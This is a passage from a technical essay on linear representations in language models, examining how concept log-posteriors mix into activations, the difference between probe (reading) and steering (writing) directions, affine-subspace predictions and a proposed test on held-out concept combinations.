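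If the past and present columns were not opposites, the activation would also have a component proportional to $\log p(\text{past} \mid x) + \log p(\text{present} \mid x)$. This sum is −1.39 when the two tenses are equally likely and falls without limit as either becomes certain, so the component would depend on how certain the tense is, regardless of which tense it is. The theorem's matrix rules out such a component, although a network could have one and still satisfy the mixing formula with a different matrix.

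Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, represent a concept with several values as a polytope, a flat-sided shape such as a triangle. They estimated vectors for more than 900 related concepts in Gemma and LLaMA-3 models. Almost any three points form a triangle, so finding two dimensions for three values, as the formula requires, is only weak evidence for it. A stronger prediction of the formula is that tense moves the activation within one plane, however clearly the text indicates the tense.

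### What a probe can recover

*Concept Component Analysis* concludes that a linear probe can recover the log-posteriors of a concept $z_i$ when $W A_i$ is approximately the identity matrix $I$. Here $W$ holds the probe's weights, with one row per concept value, and $A_i$ is the block of the mixing matrix's columns for $z_i$.

The theorem's own matrix cannot meet this condition. Adding the same amount to all the log-posteriors of a concept leaves the activation unchanged, because the columns cancel, so no probe can detect the addition. The identity matrix would pass it straight through. A condition that can hold is

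$$W A_i = I - \tfrac{1}{k}\,\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$$

where $\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$ is a $k \times k$ table of ones. For three tenses, $W A_i$ has two thirds on the diagonal and minus one third elsewhere. The probe then returns each log-posterior minus the average of the three. Nothing of value is lost, since the softmax ignores a constant shared by all its inputs and still produces the right probabilities. Liu and colleagues' proof in fact fixes the probe's outputs only up to an additive constant, which fits the corrected condition and not the identity.

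The probe must also return zero for the columns of every other concept, or its output will depend on their evidence too. It can't do this and still respond to its own concept if that concept's columns are linear combinations of the others, as when three binary concepts share two dimensions.

For binary concepts, *I Predict Therefore I Am* requires a weight vector $w$ with $w^\top(a_1 - a_0) \approx 1$. When the columns are opposites, this vector returns half the log-odds. Half is correct for each output of a two-output softmax classifier, because its probabilities depend on the difference between the outputs. A logistic regression has a single output and needs the full log-odds, so $w^\top(a_1 - a_0)$ should be 2. If it were 1, log-odds of 2 would give a probability of 0.73 instead of 0.88.

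### Reading a concept and writing it

Take activations with two entries, set $b = 0$, and let the network represent two binary concepts. The direction for past tense is (1, 0) and the direction for plural is (1, 1). For a text with log-odds of 2 for the past and −1 for the plural, the activation is

$$f(x) = 2\begin{bmatrix}1\\0\end{bmatrix} - 1\begin{bmatrix}1\\1\end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix}1\\-1\end{bmatrix}$$

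The correct probe for tense is (1, −1), which equals the activation here only by coincidence. Its inner product with the tense direction, (1, 0), is 1 and with the plural direction is 0, so applied to the activation it returns 2. Projecting the activation onto the tense direction instead gives 1, because the plural direction also has a component along (1, 0) and its negative evidence cancels half of the tense signal. The correct probe for plural is (0, 1), which returns −1.

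Each concept has a writing direction, along which its evidence enters the activation, and a reading direction, which recovers that evidence. The writing directions are the columns of $A$. The reading direction for tense also depends on the plural column, because it has to be at right angles to that column. If the tense and plural columns were at right angles to each other, each concept's reading and writing directions would be the same.

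The difference matters for steering:

| Change to the activation | Result | Log-odds of past | Log-odds of plural |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, −1) | 2 | −1 |
| Add the writing direction for tense, (1, 0) | (2, −1) | 3 | −1 |
| Add the reading direction for tense, (1, −1) | (2, −2) | 4 | −2 |
| Remove the component along (1, 0) | (0, −1) | 1 | −1 |

Adding the writing direction changes the tense and nothing else. Adding the probe's weights changes the tense more, even after adjusting for their greater length, but it also shifts the text toward the singular. A researcher who checked only the tense would probably prefer the probe's weights.

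The last row of the table shows ablation, a common technique in which a researcher deletes a concept by projecting its direction out of the activations. Here it leaves log-odds of 1 for the past. To bring the tense back to undecided without changing the number, the researcher needs two directions. They read the log-odds with (1, −1), then subtract that multiple of (1, 0), which gives (−1, −1).

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* distinguishes writing directions from reading directions by how they change with the coordinates. If an invertible matrix $T$ transforms the activations, writing directions transform by $T$ and reading directions by the inverse of its transpose. For example, doubling the first entry of every activation turns the writing direction for tense into (2, 0) and the reading direction into (0.5, −1). The probe still works, but the angle between the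 two directions grows from 45 to about 63 degrees. The paper proves that converting reading directions into writing directions consistently under all such transformations requires first choosing an inner product.

Steering vectors and probe weights are both lists of $d$ numbers, so researchers often treat them as interchangeable. According to the same paper, Bhalla and colleagues (2024) added both to activations and compared them by the angle between them. Li and colleagues (2023) also steered with probe weights, but rescaled them by how much the activations normally vary in that direction. The rescaling determines how far to push the activations, but it doesn't show whether the direction is right. Arditi and colleagues (2024) studied how models refuse requests by adding a vector at its full length and, separately, projecting the same vector out. Both interventions were effective, but in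 the two-concept example only adding the vector changes a concept by the intended amount.

### Differences between paired texts

Counterfactual pairs are the usual way to estimate a writing direction. If two texts differ only in their log-odds for one binary concept, subtracting their activations leaves the concept's column times the change in log-odds:

$$f(x_1) - f(x_0) \approx a_{\text{past}}\,\big[\text{log-odds}(x_1) - \text{log-odds}(x_0)\big]$$

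*I Predict Therefore I Am* derives a version of this for pairs in which both texts are almost certain and equally certain. If the columns are opposite, the texts don't need to be equally certain, because any increase in the log-odds gives the same direction.

When a concept has three or more values, a difference between activations involves at least two columns, because the probabilities must add up to one and a change of text therefore can't change just one log-posterior. Suppose the posteriors for past, present and future go from (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) to (0.01, 0.01, 0.98). The log-posterior of the past falls by 4.58, that of the future rises by 4.58, and the activation moves along $a_{\text{future}} - a_{\text{past}}$.

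Other concepts contribute to the difference whenever their log-posteriors change. *I Predict Therefore I Am* argues that these changes vanish as the concepts become nearly certain given the texts. But its proof divides a small change in probability by the probability itself, which may be just as small, so the result need not vanish. For example, a rise in the probability of irony from 0.0001 to 0.001 adds 2.3 to its log-odds.

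Even a perfectly controlled edit can mix columns if the concepts are correlated. Suppose that the first review has a 5 per cent chance of being negative and the second a 95 per cent chance. In both, the chance of irony is 30 per cent if the review is negative and 2 per cent if it is positive. This meets the formal definition of a suitable pair in Park and colleagues' work on the linear representation hypothesis, which requires the probabilities of the other concept to stay the same for each value of the target. But the overall chance of irony rises from 3.4 to 28.6 per cent, so the mixing formula gives

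$$f(x_1) - f(x_0) \approx 5.89\, a_{\text{negative}} + 2.43\, a_{\text{ironic}}$$

The formula contains each concept's separate posterior, and evidence about sentiment is also evidence about irony, so steering with this difference would make the model's state more ironic as well as more negative. This is an error if the goal is to change the sentiment alone, but not if the goal is to imitate a typical negative review.

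Averaging over many texts does not remove the mixing. The difference between the average activations of past and present texts contains each concept's column, multiplied by the difference in that concept's average log-odds. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, found the same kind of mixing in image models. Beards and neckties often occur together in a collection of celebrity photographs, and the estimated directions for such concepts overlapped, so adding a necktie could also add a moustache. To reduce the overlap, they retrained the directions with a penalty for not being at right angles. After 300 rounds, the directions were almost perfectly perpendicular and still separated images with and without each concept nearly as well as before.

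That last check concerns reading. If the true writing directions are not perpendicular, making them perpendicular can make steering worse. In the two-concept example, subtracting the part of the tense direction (1, 0) that lies along the plural direction (1, 1) leaves (0.5, −0.5). This is the reading direction for tense at half its length, and adding it also changes grammatical number. However, Erogullari and colleagues report cleaner steering, which suggests that much of the overlap in their case came from the photographs rather than the network.

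In *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026) start with differences that mix several concepts and try to separate them afterwards. One of their pairs is "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame", which differ in three of five attributes, so the difference combines three columns of the mixing matrix. They prove that an autoencoder trained to explain each difference with as few changes as possible can recover the individual directions, up to their order and scale. The proof requires, among other conditions, that no two concepts always change together and that the activation has at least as many entries as there are varying concepts.

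An appendix to *Concept Component Analysis* offers another account of difference vectors. It suggests that "differences across rows" of $A$ could correspond to the vectors found with counterfactual pairs. This cannot be right as it stands. In the two-concept example, with columns for past, present, plural and singular, the matrix is

$$A = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & -1 & 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & -1 \end{bmatrix}$$

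Subtracting the second row from the first gives (1, −1, 0, 0). This vector has four entries, one for each concept value, while an activation has two, so it cannot be a difference between activations. It shows that the first neuron responds to tense and the second does not, but a change of coordinates would alter that. Difference vectors are combinations of columns. The appendix's next sentence implies this when it aligns the difference for a single concept with "the corresponding column".

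The slip may come from an experiment in *I Predict Therefore I Am* in which the rows of a matrix do hold concept directions. Liu and colleagues computed activation differences for 27 binary concepts and made them the rows of one matrix. They made the weights of 27 linear probes the columns of another, scaled every vector to length one, and multiplied the two matrices. In models from the LLaMA and Pythia families, the product was close to the identity matrix. They take this as support for their probe condition.

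The diagonal of that product is weak evidence, because a probe that scores the second text of a pair above the first must have a positive inner product with their difference, whatever the geometry. The formula also doesn't predict a diagonal of exactly one after scaling. In the two-concept example, it would be 0.71. The small values off the diagonal are more informative, because the formula requires each probe to be perpendicular to the other concepts' directions. But unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually close to perpendicular, so these values could be small even if the formula were wrong.

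### An inner product that makes the two directions agree

Park and colleagues distinguished reading directions from writing directions in 2023, without assuming a mixing matrix. A concept's reading direction is the shared direction of token-vector differences, such as $g(\text{queen}) - g(\text{king})$, and its writing direction is the shared direction of activation differences. They prove that adding a concept's writing direction to an activation makes that concept more likely in the output without changing the probabilities of other concepts, provided that the concepts are causally separable, meaning that each can vary independently of the other. They also prove that the writing direction of one such concept is perpendicular to the reading direction of every other. Likewise, in the example, (1, 0) is perpendicular to (0, 1), and (1, 1) is perpendicular to (1, −1).

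They then look for an inner product that would make the distinction disappear. The ordinary inner product of $u$ and $v$ is $u^\top v$, and a more general one is $u^\top M v$, where $M$ is a symmetric matrix that gives every nonzero vector a positive length. Park and colleagues call an inner product causal if it makes the reading directions of all causally separable concepts perpendicular. Given enough such concepts to span the space, they prove that multiplying a concept's reading direction by $M$ produces its writing direction. In the example, the matrix

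$$M = \begin{bmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

turns (1, −1) into (1, 0) and (0, 1) into (1, 1). A researcher who knew $M$ could build steering vectors from probes, or from pairs of words, without having to find matched pairs of texts.

Finding $M$ directly would require the directions of a great many concepts, so Park and colleagues use a statistical shortcut. If one picks a word at random from the vocabulary, learning that it is French reveals little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. They assume that this holds for all causally separable concepts, and show that the inverse of the covariance matrix of the token vectors is then a suitable choice:

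$$M = \mathrm{Cov}(g)^{-1}$$

The choice is not unique, because requiring perpendicularity leaves $d$ numbers free. Park and colleagues set them all to one for convenience. In experiments on a LLaMA-2 model with 7 billion parameters, they found shared directions for a variety of concepts and evidence that this inner product reflects their meaning. They also used directions from word pairs to build working probes and steering vectors.

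A $d$-dimensional space has at most $d$ mutually perpendicular directions under any inner product, so if a network mixes evidence about more than $d$ freely varying concepts, no choice of $M$ can make reading and writing agree for all of them.

*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the causal inner product to place texts and tokens in one shared space. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, object that the perpendicular directions Park and colleagues observed occur practically everywhere, including where they should not. Directions in high-dimensional spaces tend to be nearly perpendicular, and multiplying by an inverse covariance removes correlations by construction. The objection weakens the case for treating the angles as evidence of meaning, but it does not affect the theorems or the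 finding that the resulting vectors can steer a model.

The ordinary inner product may also be less arbitrary than the symmetry of the softmax suggests. Jiang and colleagues argue that the bias of gradient descent can lead a network to represent independent concepts as directions that are almost perpendicular under this inner product. Where this happens, probe weights and steering vectors would nearly coincide, so confusing them would do little harm.

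Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, replace the fixed inner product with information geometry, which measures a change in the activation by its effect on the output probabilities. They use it to develop dual steering, which steers with linear probes, and prove that this method changes the target concept while changing other concepts as little as possible. They also report more controllable and stable results in experiments. The usual metric of information geometry for a softmax is again a covariance of the token vectors, but it weights each token by its current probability, whereas the 2023 version weights all tokens equally. The displacement that matches a given probe therefore varies from text to text, whereas under the mixing formula a binary concept has the same writing direction in every text.

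## When inputs sharing a concept value lie in an affine subspace

The mixing formula restricts where texts with the same evidence can lie. If all the concepts are binary and the approximation is exact, the formula becomes

$$f(x) = b + \lambda_1(x)\,a_1 + \lambda_2(x)\,a_2 + \dots + \lambda_\ell(x)\,a_\ell$$

where $\lambda_i(x)$ is the log-odds of concept $i$ and $a_i$ is its writing direction. Now take only the texts for which the first concept's log-odds equal some number $c$. Their activations all have the form

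$$(b + c\,a_1) + t_2\,a_2 + \dots + t_\ell\,a_\ell$$

The part in brackets is the same for all of these texts, and only the numbers $t_2$ to $t_\ell$ vary. The points of this form make up an affine subspace, a flat set such as a line or a plane that need not pass through the origin. It is parallel to the span (the set of all weighted sums) of the other concepts' directions. Changing $c$ shifts the subspace along $a_1$ without rotating it. The same argument works for a concept with three or more values if all its posteriors stay fixed, whether or not its columns sum to zero.

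In the two-concept example, the direction for past tense is (1, 0) and the direction for plural is (1, 1). Texts with log-odds of 2 for past tense have activations $(2, 0) + t\,(1, 1)$, such as (1, −1), (2, 0) and (3, 1). These points form a line on which the first entry minus the second is always 2. Texts with log-odds of 3 form a parallel line through (3, 0).

The two lines are 0.71 apart. If the plural direction were (1, 0.1), which is almost the same as the tense direction, they would be only 0.10 apart. In a real network the formula is at best approximate, so activations would scatter around each line, and at that spacing a small remainder would be enough to make the activations around neighbouring lines overlap.

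### A value covers a region

Suppose we know only that a text is more likely to be plural than singular. In this example, the log-odds of plural are the second entry of the activation, so that entry must be positive, and the possible activations fill the upper half of the plane. Requiring a probability of at least 0.9 raises the boundary from 0 to about 2.2, but the region is still a half-plane.

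A half-plane is not an affine subspace. An affine subspace contains the whole line through any two of its points, but the line through the plural points (0, 1) and (0, 2) also passes through (0, −1), which is singular. The smallest affine subspace that contains every plural text is the entire plane, which also contains every singular text.

With three tenses, the region where the past is most likely has one boundary with the present and another with the future, so it is a wedge in the plane of tense. If the past must be more likely than the other two combined, the boundary is a curve. All of these regions are convex, meaning the straight segment between any two points in a region stays inside it.

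In an appendix, Liu and colleagues suggest that examples with similar concept values "tend to cluster along certain affine subspaces". The mixing formula implies this if "similar" means having similar posteriors. If it refers to the values themselves, the clustering follows from a simpler additive model, in which each value contributes one fixed vector however strong the evidence is. The activations for all past-tense texts would then include the same past vector, so they would all lie in one affine subspace. Finding that texts with the same value lie close to one affine subspace would therefore favour the simpler model over the mixing formula, unless the evidence happened to be equally strong in all the texts.

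### Too many concepts fill the space

Add a third concept to the example, sentiment, with the writing direction (0, 1). Texts with log-odds of 2 for the past now have activations

$$(2, 0) + s\,(1, 1) + t\,(0, 1)$$

With suitable $s$ and $t$, this expression reaches every point of the plane, so fixing the tense no longer rules out any activation. For example, the activation (1, −1) can come from log-odds of 2 for the past, −1 for the plural and 0 for positive sentiment, or from log-odds of −1, 2 and −3. The activation alone therefore doesn't determine whether the text is in the past tense.

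In general, the affine subspace has as many dimensions as the other concepts have independent directions. Once these directions span all $d$ dimensions of the activation space, the affine subspace is the whole space. This could easily happen in practice. Liu and colleagues fit dictionaries with 32,768 entries to activations with at most a few thousand dimensions, and they discuss having more concepts than dimensions as a difficulty for recovery. If a network mixes evidence about that many freely varying concepts, the geometric prediction is true of any collection of activations and so provides no information about them.

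The prediction can be tested only when few concepts vary at once. A researcher could use templates to write sentences that vary only in tense and ten other binary concepts. The fixed concepts then contribute only a constant to the activations. If the eleven directions are independent, the activations of all the sentences should occupy eleven dimensions, and those of sentences with the same log-odds for tense should occupy ten. The test needs many more than eleven sentences with the same log-odds, because any eleven points lie in some ten-dimensional affine subspace.

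Even if each text involves only a few concepts, the activations can span a high-dimensional affine subspace when different texts involve different concepts. Suppose that each text with log-odds of 2 for the past involves either number or sentiment, but never both. The activations then form two crossing lines, and the smallest affine subspace containing both is again the whole plane. A union of several low-dimensional flat sets would describe these activations correctly.

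### Certainty spreads the groups out

The theorem behind the mixing formula applies when the text almost determines the concepts. But near certainty, small differences in probability become large differences in log-odds:

| Probability of past, out of two tenses | Entropy in bits | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 2.2 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 | 4.6 |
| 0.999 | 0.01 | 6.9 |
| 0.999999 | 0.00002 | 13.8 |

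The entropy in the last three rows is below 0.15 bits, as Liu and colleagues found for most concepts in the larger Pythia models. Yet a group of past-tense texts that covers these three rows spans 9.2 units of log-odds, twice the distance from a text with even odds to the first of the three. The log-odds can grow without limit as the entropy approaches zero, so the theorem's condition does not limit how widely the log-odds in such a group can vary.

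The conditions for the formula therefore conflict with those for its clearest geometric consequence. Texts that share a concept value would lie in the same affine subspace if they had equal log-odds, but the theorem applies where their log-odds can differ most. It does not apply to undecided texts, whose log-odds vary much less.

Most current language models also limit how far a group can spread, because they rescale the last activation before the softmax, which keeps its length within bounds. The contribution of a concept then has to level off as certainty increases, and the groups become more compact. They might look like the flat sets in Liu and colleagues' appendix, but the flatness would come from the mixing formula failing at high certainty.

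### Other sets with the same name

Other researchers also describe concepts as affine subspaces or as subspaces, but often mean a different space or put different things in the set. The definition closest to the one derived here is in the work of Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*. They assume that every observation, such as an image, comes from a vector $Z$ of hidden variables through a function that may be highly nonlinear. A concept is a matrix $R$, and all observations that satisfy

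$$RZ = v$$

share the valuation $v$. For example, one row of $R$ might measure how red an object is, and $v$ would then be the intensity of the red. The affine subspace lies in the space of hidden variables, and it contains the hidden vectors of all images with that intensity. The rows of $R$ are reading directions. If activations took the place of $Z$, the line for log-odds of 2 in the tense example would be the case $R = (1, -1)$ and $v = 2$.

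Rajendran and colleagues get flatness by definition, whereas the mixing formula predicts it. They ask what could be learned from data if concepts were flat in some hidden space, and prove that $n$ one-dimensional concepts can be recovered from $n + 2$ suitable datasets, up to their order, scale and a shift. When they turn to language models, they take it as given from earlier experiments that truthfulness is already linear. Their definition of a dataset also allows for noise. If $p(z)$ describes how common each hidden vector is in general, and $q$ is the distribution of the noise, then a dataset collected for a one-dimensional concept with reading direction $r$ follows

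$$p_C(z) \propto p(z)\, q\big(v - r^\top z\big)$$

Hidden vectors in the dataset are most common near the affine subspace and become gradually less common further away. This is probably the closest fit to an affine subspace that we can expect from real activations.

*Localizing and Evaluating Multinomial Concepts with Affine Subspaces* (ICML 2026) works in activation space, but its affine subspace covers a whole concept with all its values. *MAxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of set, written as $\{Lq + b\}$, where $b$ is a central point, the columns of $L$ are a few perpendicular directions, and $q$ can be any list of coefficients. For the concept "animals", the set should contain the activations that occur just before the name of any animal. Under the mixing formula, the directions in $L$ would come from the concept's own columns, whereas the flat set for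 one fixed amount of evidence runs along the columns of all the other concepts.

Both works test their sets for precision and recall. Appapogu and colleagues draw random points from the set, blend each one into the model's activation while the model answers an unrelated prompt, and have another language model judge the answers. For the concept "animal", precision is high if the answers mention animals, and recall is high if they mention many kinds of animal. The final score, out of 2, also reflects whether the text is fluent and follows the prompt. In Gemma-3-1B, five ways of fitting an affine subspace averaged between 1.54 and 1.59 over six concepts, while the two methods that used a single direction averaged 1.04 and 0.68. The answers often named animals, plants or countries that were missing from the data used to fit the set.

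This shows that a concept with many values needs more than one direction, as the mixing formula also implies. But much of the advantage came from the central point. Points scattered around it in random directions scored 1.39, but did much worse in the other three models. The central point is an average over sentences that are about to name an animal, so it includes whatever else those sentences have in common. Appapogu and colleagues also had to tune how far from the central point to sample, because an affine subspace extends without limit and distant points lie outside the model's usual range. They therefore tested only a bounded cloud of points within the subspace.

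The "Gaussian concept subspace" in *Beyond Single Concept Vector* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) is a cloud of probe weight vectors, not activations. For a concept such as "bird", Zhao and colleagues trained 1,000 linear probes, each on a different random selection of 2,000 texts from a pool of 10,000. They then described the 1,000 weight vectors by their mean and the variance of each entry. Each vector is a direction for reading the concept from activations, and the cloud extends in every dimension, so it isn't a subspace in the usual sense. Its width shows how much a probe depends on the choice of training texts, and would presumably shrink if each probe had more of them. Zhao and colleagues found vectors from this cloud useful for making film reviews more joyful without losing fluency, but the cloud reveals little about where the activations for texts about birds lie.

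In *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023) look for concepts in image models by grouping activations that are weighted sums of a few others in the same group. Each group gives a linear subspace, which must pass through the origin, and the length of an activation's component in that subspace measures how strongly the concept is expressed. Doubling an activation in a linear subspace keeps it there, but doubling (3, 1), which is on the line for log-odds of 2, gives (6, 2), which has log-odds of 4. MCD is designed for activations that lie in a union of linear subspaces, not in parallel affine subspaces that miss the origin.

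### Days on a circle

Several findings suggest that concepts have shapes other than straight lines. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to search for features that need more than one dimension. They found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in calendar order around one circle and the months around another. They also showed that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to add days or months, for example to work out which day is two days after Monday.

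A circle can be consistent with the mixing formula. Suppose the columns for the seven days have length one and point from the centre of a regular heptagon to its corners, so they add up to zero. If a text makes Monday almost certain and gives each other day a probability of 0.001, the activation lies 6.9 units from the centre in Monday's direction. If the probabilities of the other days rise equally, the activation moves towards the centre along the same line. Texts that each favour a different day equally strongly therefore have activations on a circle, and a text with no information about the day has its activation at the centre.

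The formula also predicts what happens when a text is torn between two days. If Monday and Tuesday are equally likely and the other five days still have a probability of 0.001 each, the activation is

$$6.2\,(a_{\text{Monday}} + a_{\text{Tuesday}})$$

This point lies exactly halfway between the two days' directions, at a distance of 11.2. It is further out than the activation for a text that makes it certain the day is Monday.

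*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reports activations for sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", with wording that favoured each day to varying degrees. Activations for evenly balanced sentences were 21 to 27 per cent closer to the centre than those for sentences fully committed to one day. They also stayed near the direction of one of the two days, typically about a fifth of the way to the next day. The mixing formula places them halfway between the two days and, for neighbouring days, further from the centre than observed. This is evidence against the formula, but it is not decisive, because the sentences state both days quite clearly and so may not leave the model uncertain about the day in the sense that the posterior requires.

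Gupta and colleagues also doubt that the circle is continuous. They shifted activations around it in an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B and found that the later computation changed little near each day and quickly in between, as if there were seven separate states. Engels and colleagues had reported that the circle represents time continuously, with early hours shifting a day towards the one before. Gupta and colleagues reproduced these shifts but found that they were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused similarly small shifts. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while a shift of the same length in a direction outside the plane of the circle changed it by one to two hours. Time of day and day of the week thus seem to have largely separate directions, which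 fits an additive mixture.

Their results for ordinary web text support additivity more directly. They took excerpts ending in a day of the week and replaced that word with each of the other six days. Activations for the same day were scattered by 0.65 times the circle's radius, while neighbouring days were 0.90 radii apart. Subtracting the average activation over the seven versions of each excerpt reduced the scatter to 0.23. Most of the scatter therefore came from the preceding words, which moved all seven days by nearly the same vector. In the plane of the circle, these shifts can move a Monday to where a Tuesday would otherwise be, much as sentiment filled the plane in the example with three concepts.

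Some of this additivity is built into the network, which starts from a fixed vector for the last word and adds to it at each layer. Swapping "Monday" for "Tuesday" therefore always makes the same initial change. The context also stretched or shrank the pattern somewhat, which is an interaction rather than an additive effect.

### Curves and convex regions

Curved shapes are harder to reconcile with the formula when the concept is a simple quantity. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a small network trained to predict the next image of a simulated car in a valley. The activations for different positions of the car formed a curve. Moving an activation along this curve made the car in the predicted image move smoothly up and down the hill. Moving it in a straight line between two points on the curve produced garbled images and sometimes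 made the car jump to an unrelated position.

To compare this with the mixing formula, divide the road into numbered positions $v$ and treat each one as a value of a single concept. Suppose that the evidence from an image is bell-shaped, centred on the position $m$ with a constant width $s$:

$$\log p(v \mid x) = -\frac{(v - m)^2}{2s^2} - C(x)$$

The term $C(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Multiplying each log-posterior by its column and adding up gives

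$$\sum_v a_v \log p(v \mid x) = \frac{m}{s^2} \sum_v v\,a_v - \frac{1}{2s^2}\sum_v v^2 a_v$$

The terms with $m^2$ and $C(x)$ are the same for every position, and the columns sum to zero, so these terms cancel. Only the first term on the right depends on where the car is, and it moves the activation along a straight line. If we average the activations for two positions, the model should therefore draw the car halfway between those positions.

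The experiment found the opposite. But the theorem applies to networks that predict tokens with a softmax, which this one does not, and evidence that is not bell-shaped could turn the line into a curve. Goodfire also lists curves found in language models, including one for years in history. How much such curves matter in practice seems to vary. When Appapogu and colleagues steered models towards days of the week, sampling from a fitted curve scored 1.93 in Gemma-3-27B and the best affine subspace scored 1.84. In Llama-3.1-8B, the curve scored 1.71 and the best affine subspace scored 1.81.

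Concepts' contributions can add even if each one lies on a curve. For example, an activation could be the sum of a point on a curve for the day and a point on another curve for the year. Texts from the same day would then lie on a shifted copy of the year curve rather than on a straight line. For the affine prediction to hold, the contributions of the other concepts must also fill flat sets.

Fel, Kowal and Byun use this weaker assumption in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*. Their method reconstructs an activation as a sum of contributions from a few subspaces, and the contributions from each subspace can form any shape within it. In DINOv3, an image model, they allowed each concept up to 16 dimensions, but most concepts used only two to four. The activations within a subspace usually formed a dense cloud rather than a line. One such cloud covered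 the parts of an arch, from its base to its top.

Additivity would face a more serious problem if the directions themselves varied across activation space, because the mixing formula allows only one set of directions for all regions. *From Directions to Regions* divides the activation space of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B into regions, each with its own centre and local directions. This regional model often steered better than sparse autoencoders. But better steering alone does not show that the directions differ, because a single concept with many values could also need several regions.

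Another alternative keeps the sum but bounds each contribution. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2026) study DINOv2, an earlier image model, and propose that each concept is a convex region whose corners are typical examples. The model would represent an image patch showing a brown, fluffy rabbit by adding a point near "rabbit" in the animal region to points near "brown" and "fluffy" in the colour and texture regions. The set of all such sums is called the Minkowski sum of these regions.

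Fel and colleagues present the proposal as a working hypothesis and argue for it partly from the architecture. Each attention head in these networks computes a weighted average of vectors, with non-negative weights that sum to one. The possible averages of a given set of vectors form a convex region, and the layer adds the outputs of its heads. This shows how a network could produce a sum of convex regions, but not that the regions match concepts like animals and colours. The rest of the argument comes from a dictionary of 32,000 directions fitted to DINOv2. The directions overlapped more, and were concentrated in fewer dimensions, than the usual picture of nearly perpendicular features would suggest.

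Bounded regions alone would not distinguish this hypothesis from the mixing formula, which also produces them if the network can only represent log-odds between, say, −5 and 5. Each binary concept then contributes a point on a line segment, and a sum of line segments is also a sum of convex regions. The two accounts differ in how far a change in evidence moves the activation. Suppose that the weight on "rabbit" equals the probability that the patch shows a rabbit. When this probability rises from 0.99 to 0.9999, the weight changes by less than 0.01 and the activation hardly moves. Under the mixing formula, the activation moves about as far as it did when the probability rose from 0.5 to 0.99, because the log-odds rise by about 4.6 in both cases.

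## Testing the structure by grouping activations by concept value

If the mixing formula is right, the activations for texts with equal evidence about one concept lie in a common affine subspace. Testing this in a trained model requires texts in which only a few known concepts vary. It also requires leaving some combinations of the concepts' values out of the fit, then checking the prediction on them.

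### A test on unseen combinations

Before looking at any activations, the researcher chooses the concepts, such as tense, number, sentiment, formality, negation and grammatical person, with two values each. Otherwise, the researcher could add terms later to make the sum fit almost any result. For example, if past-tense plural texts had activations that the sum didn't predict, a new concept with the values "past and plural" and "anything else" would explain them perfectly.

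Six such concepts have 64 combinations of values. Ordinary text covers these very unevenly, so the researcher writes several dozen sentences for each combination, using the same nouns, verbs and topics throughout. Every sentence should end with the same word, such as "and", so that the final word's own vector is the same in every group.

The prediction is about texts with equal log-odds, so the researcher needs to know how strongly each sentence indicates its tense, not just its tense label. This estimate can't be taken from the model's last activation, because a linear probe's output and the model's log-ratio of "was" to "is" are both linear in that activation. Texts with the same value of either therefore lie in a flat set by definition. Human readers could supply independent estimates, but it would be better to train a small model on an artificial language with known probabilities, for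 which Bayes's rule gives the exact posteriors.

The next step is to record the last activation for every sentence and average the activations within each combination. Suppose that 48 combinations are for fitting and 16 for testing, and that half of each set is in the past tense. The researcher then has 24 averages for fitting the affine subspace of the past. Its centre $c$ is their mean, and principal component analysis finds the perpendicular directions along which they vary most. The formula fixes the number of directions at five, one for each of the other binary concepts. If these directions are the columns of $L$, the distance of a new average $m$ from the subspace is

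$$\big\lVert (m - c) - L L^\top (m - c) \big\rVert$$

The researcher computes this distance for the eight past-tense combinations left out of the fit and, for comparison, for new sentences from the 24 combinations used in the fit. If the formula holds, the two sets of distances should be about equal. The subspace for the present should also be parallel to the one for the past, so the same five directions should work for both.

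The evidence would count against the claim if the distances were much larger for the unseen combinations, the subspaces were not parallel, or fitting the averages kept requiring more directions. If the concepts did not combine additively at all, the 32 past-tense averages could span 31 dimensions instead of five. Finding that unseen past-tense texts are closer to the past subspace than to the present one is not enough to support the claim, because any probe that works on new combinations would give a similar result.

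If the evidence about tense varies between combinations, the past-tense averages also spread along the tense direction, and a fit with five directions can fail even if the formula is true. A weaker test avoids this problem by checking only whether all 64 averages lie in a single six-dimensional affine subspace. They should, however strong the evidence is, provided that the two columns of each concept are opposite, as the theorem requires. An arbitrary set of 64 points would span 63 dimensions.

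The averaging matters because individual texts differ in much more than the chosen concepts. *The Illusion of Control* (2026) fitted an additive model to encoders' representations of reviews covering 40 combinations of four attributes, such as sentiment and type of cuisine. Even for the largest encoder, the model left more than half the variance unexplained. But some of this variance came from differences in wording between reviews with the same attributes, so the figure does not measure how far the attributes' effects depart from additivity.

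### Labels, clusters and pictures

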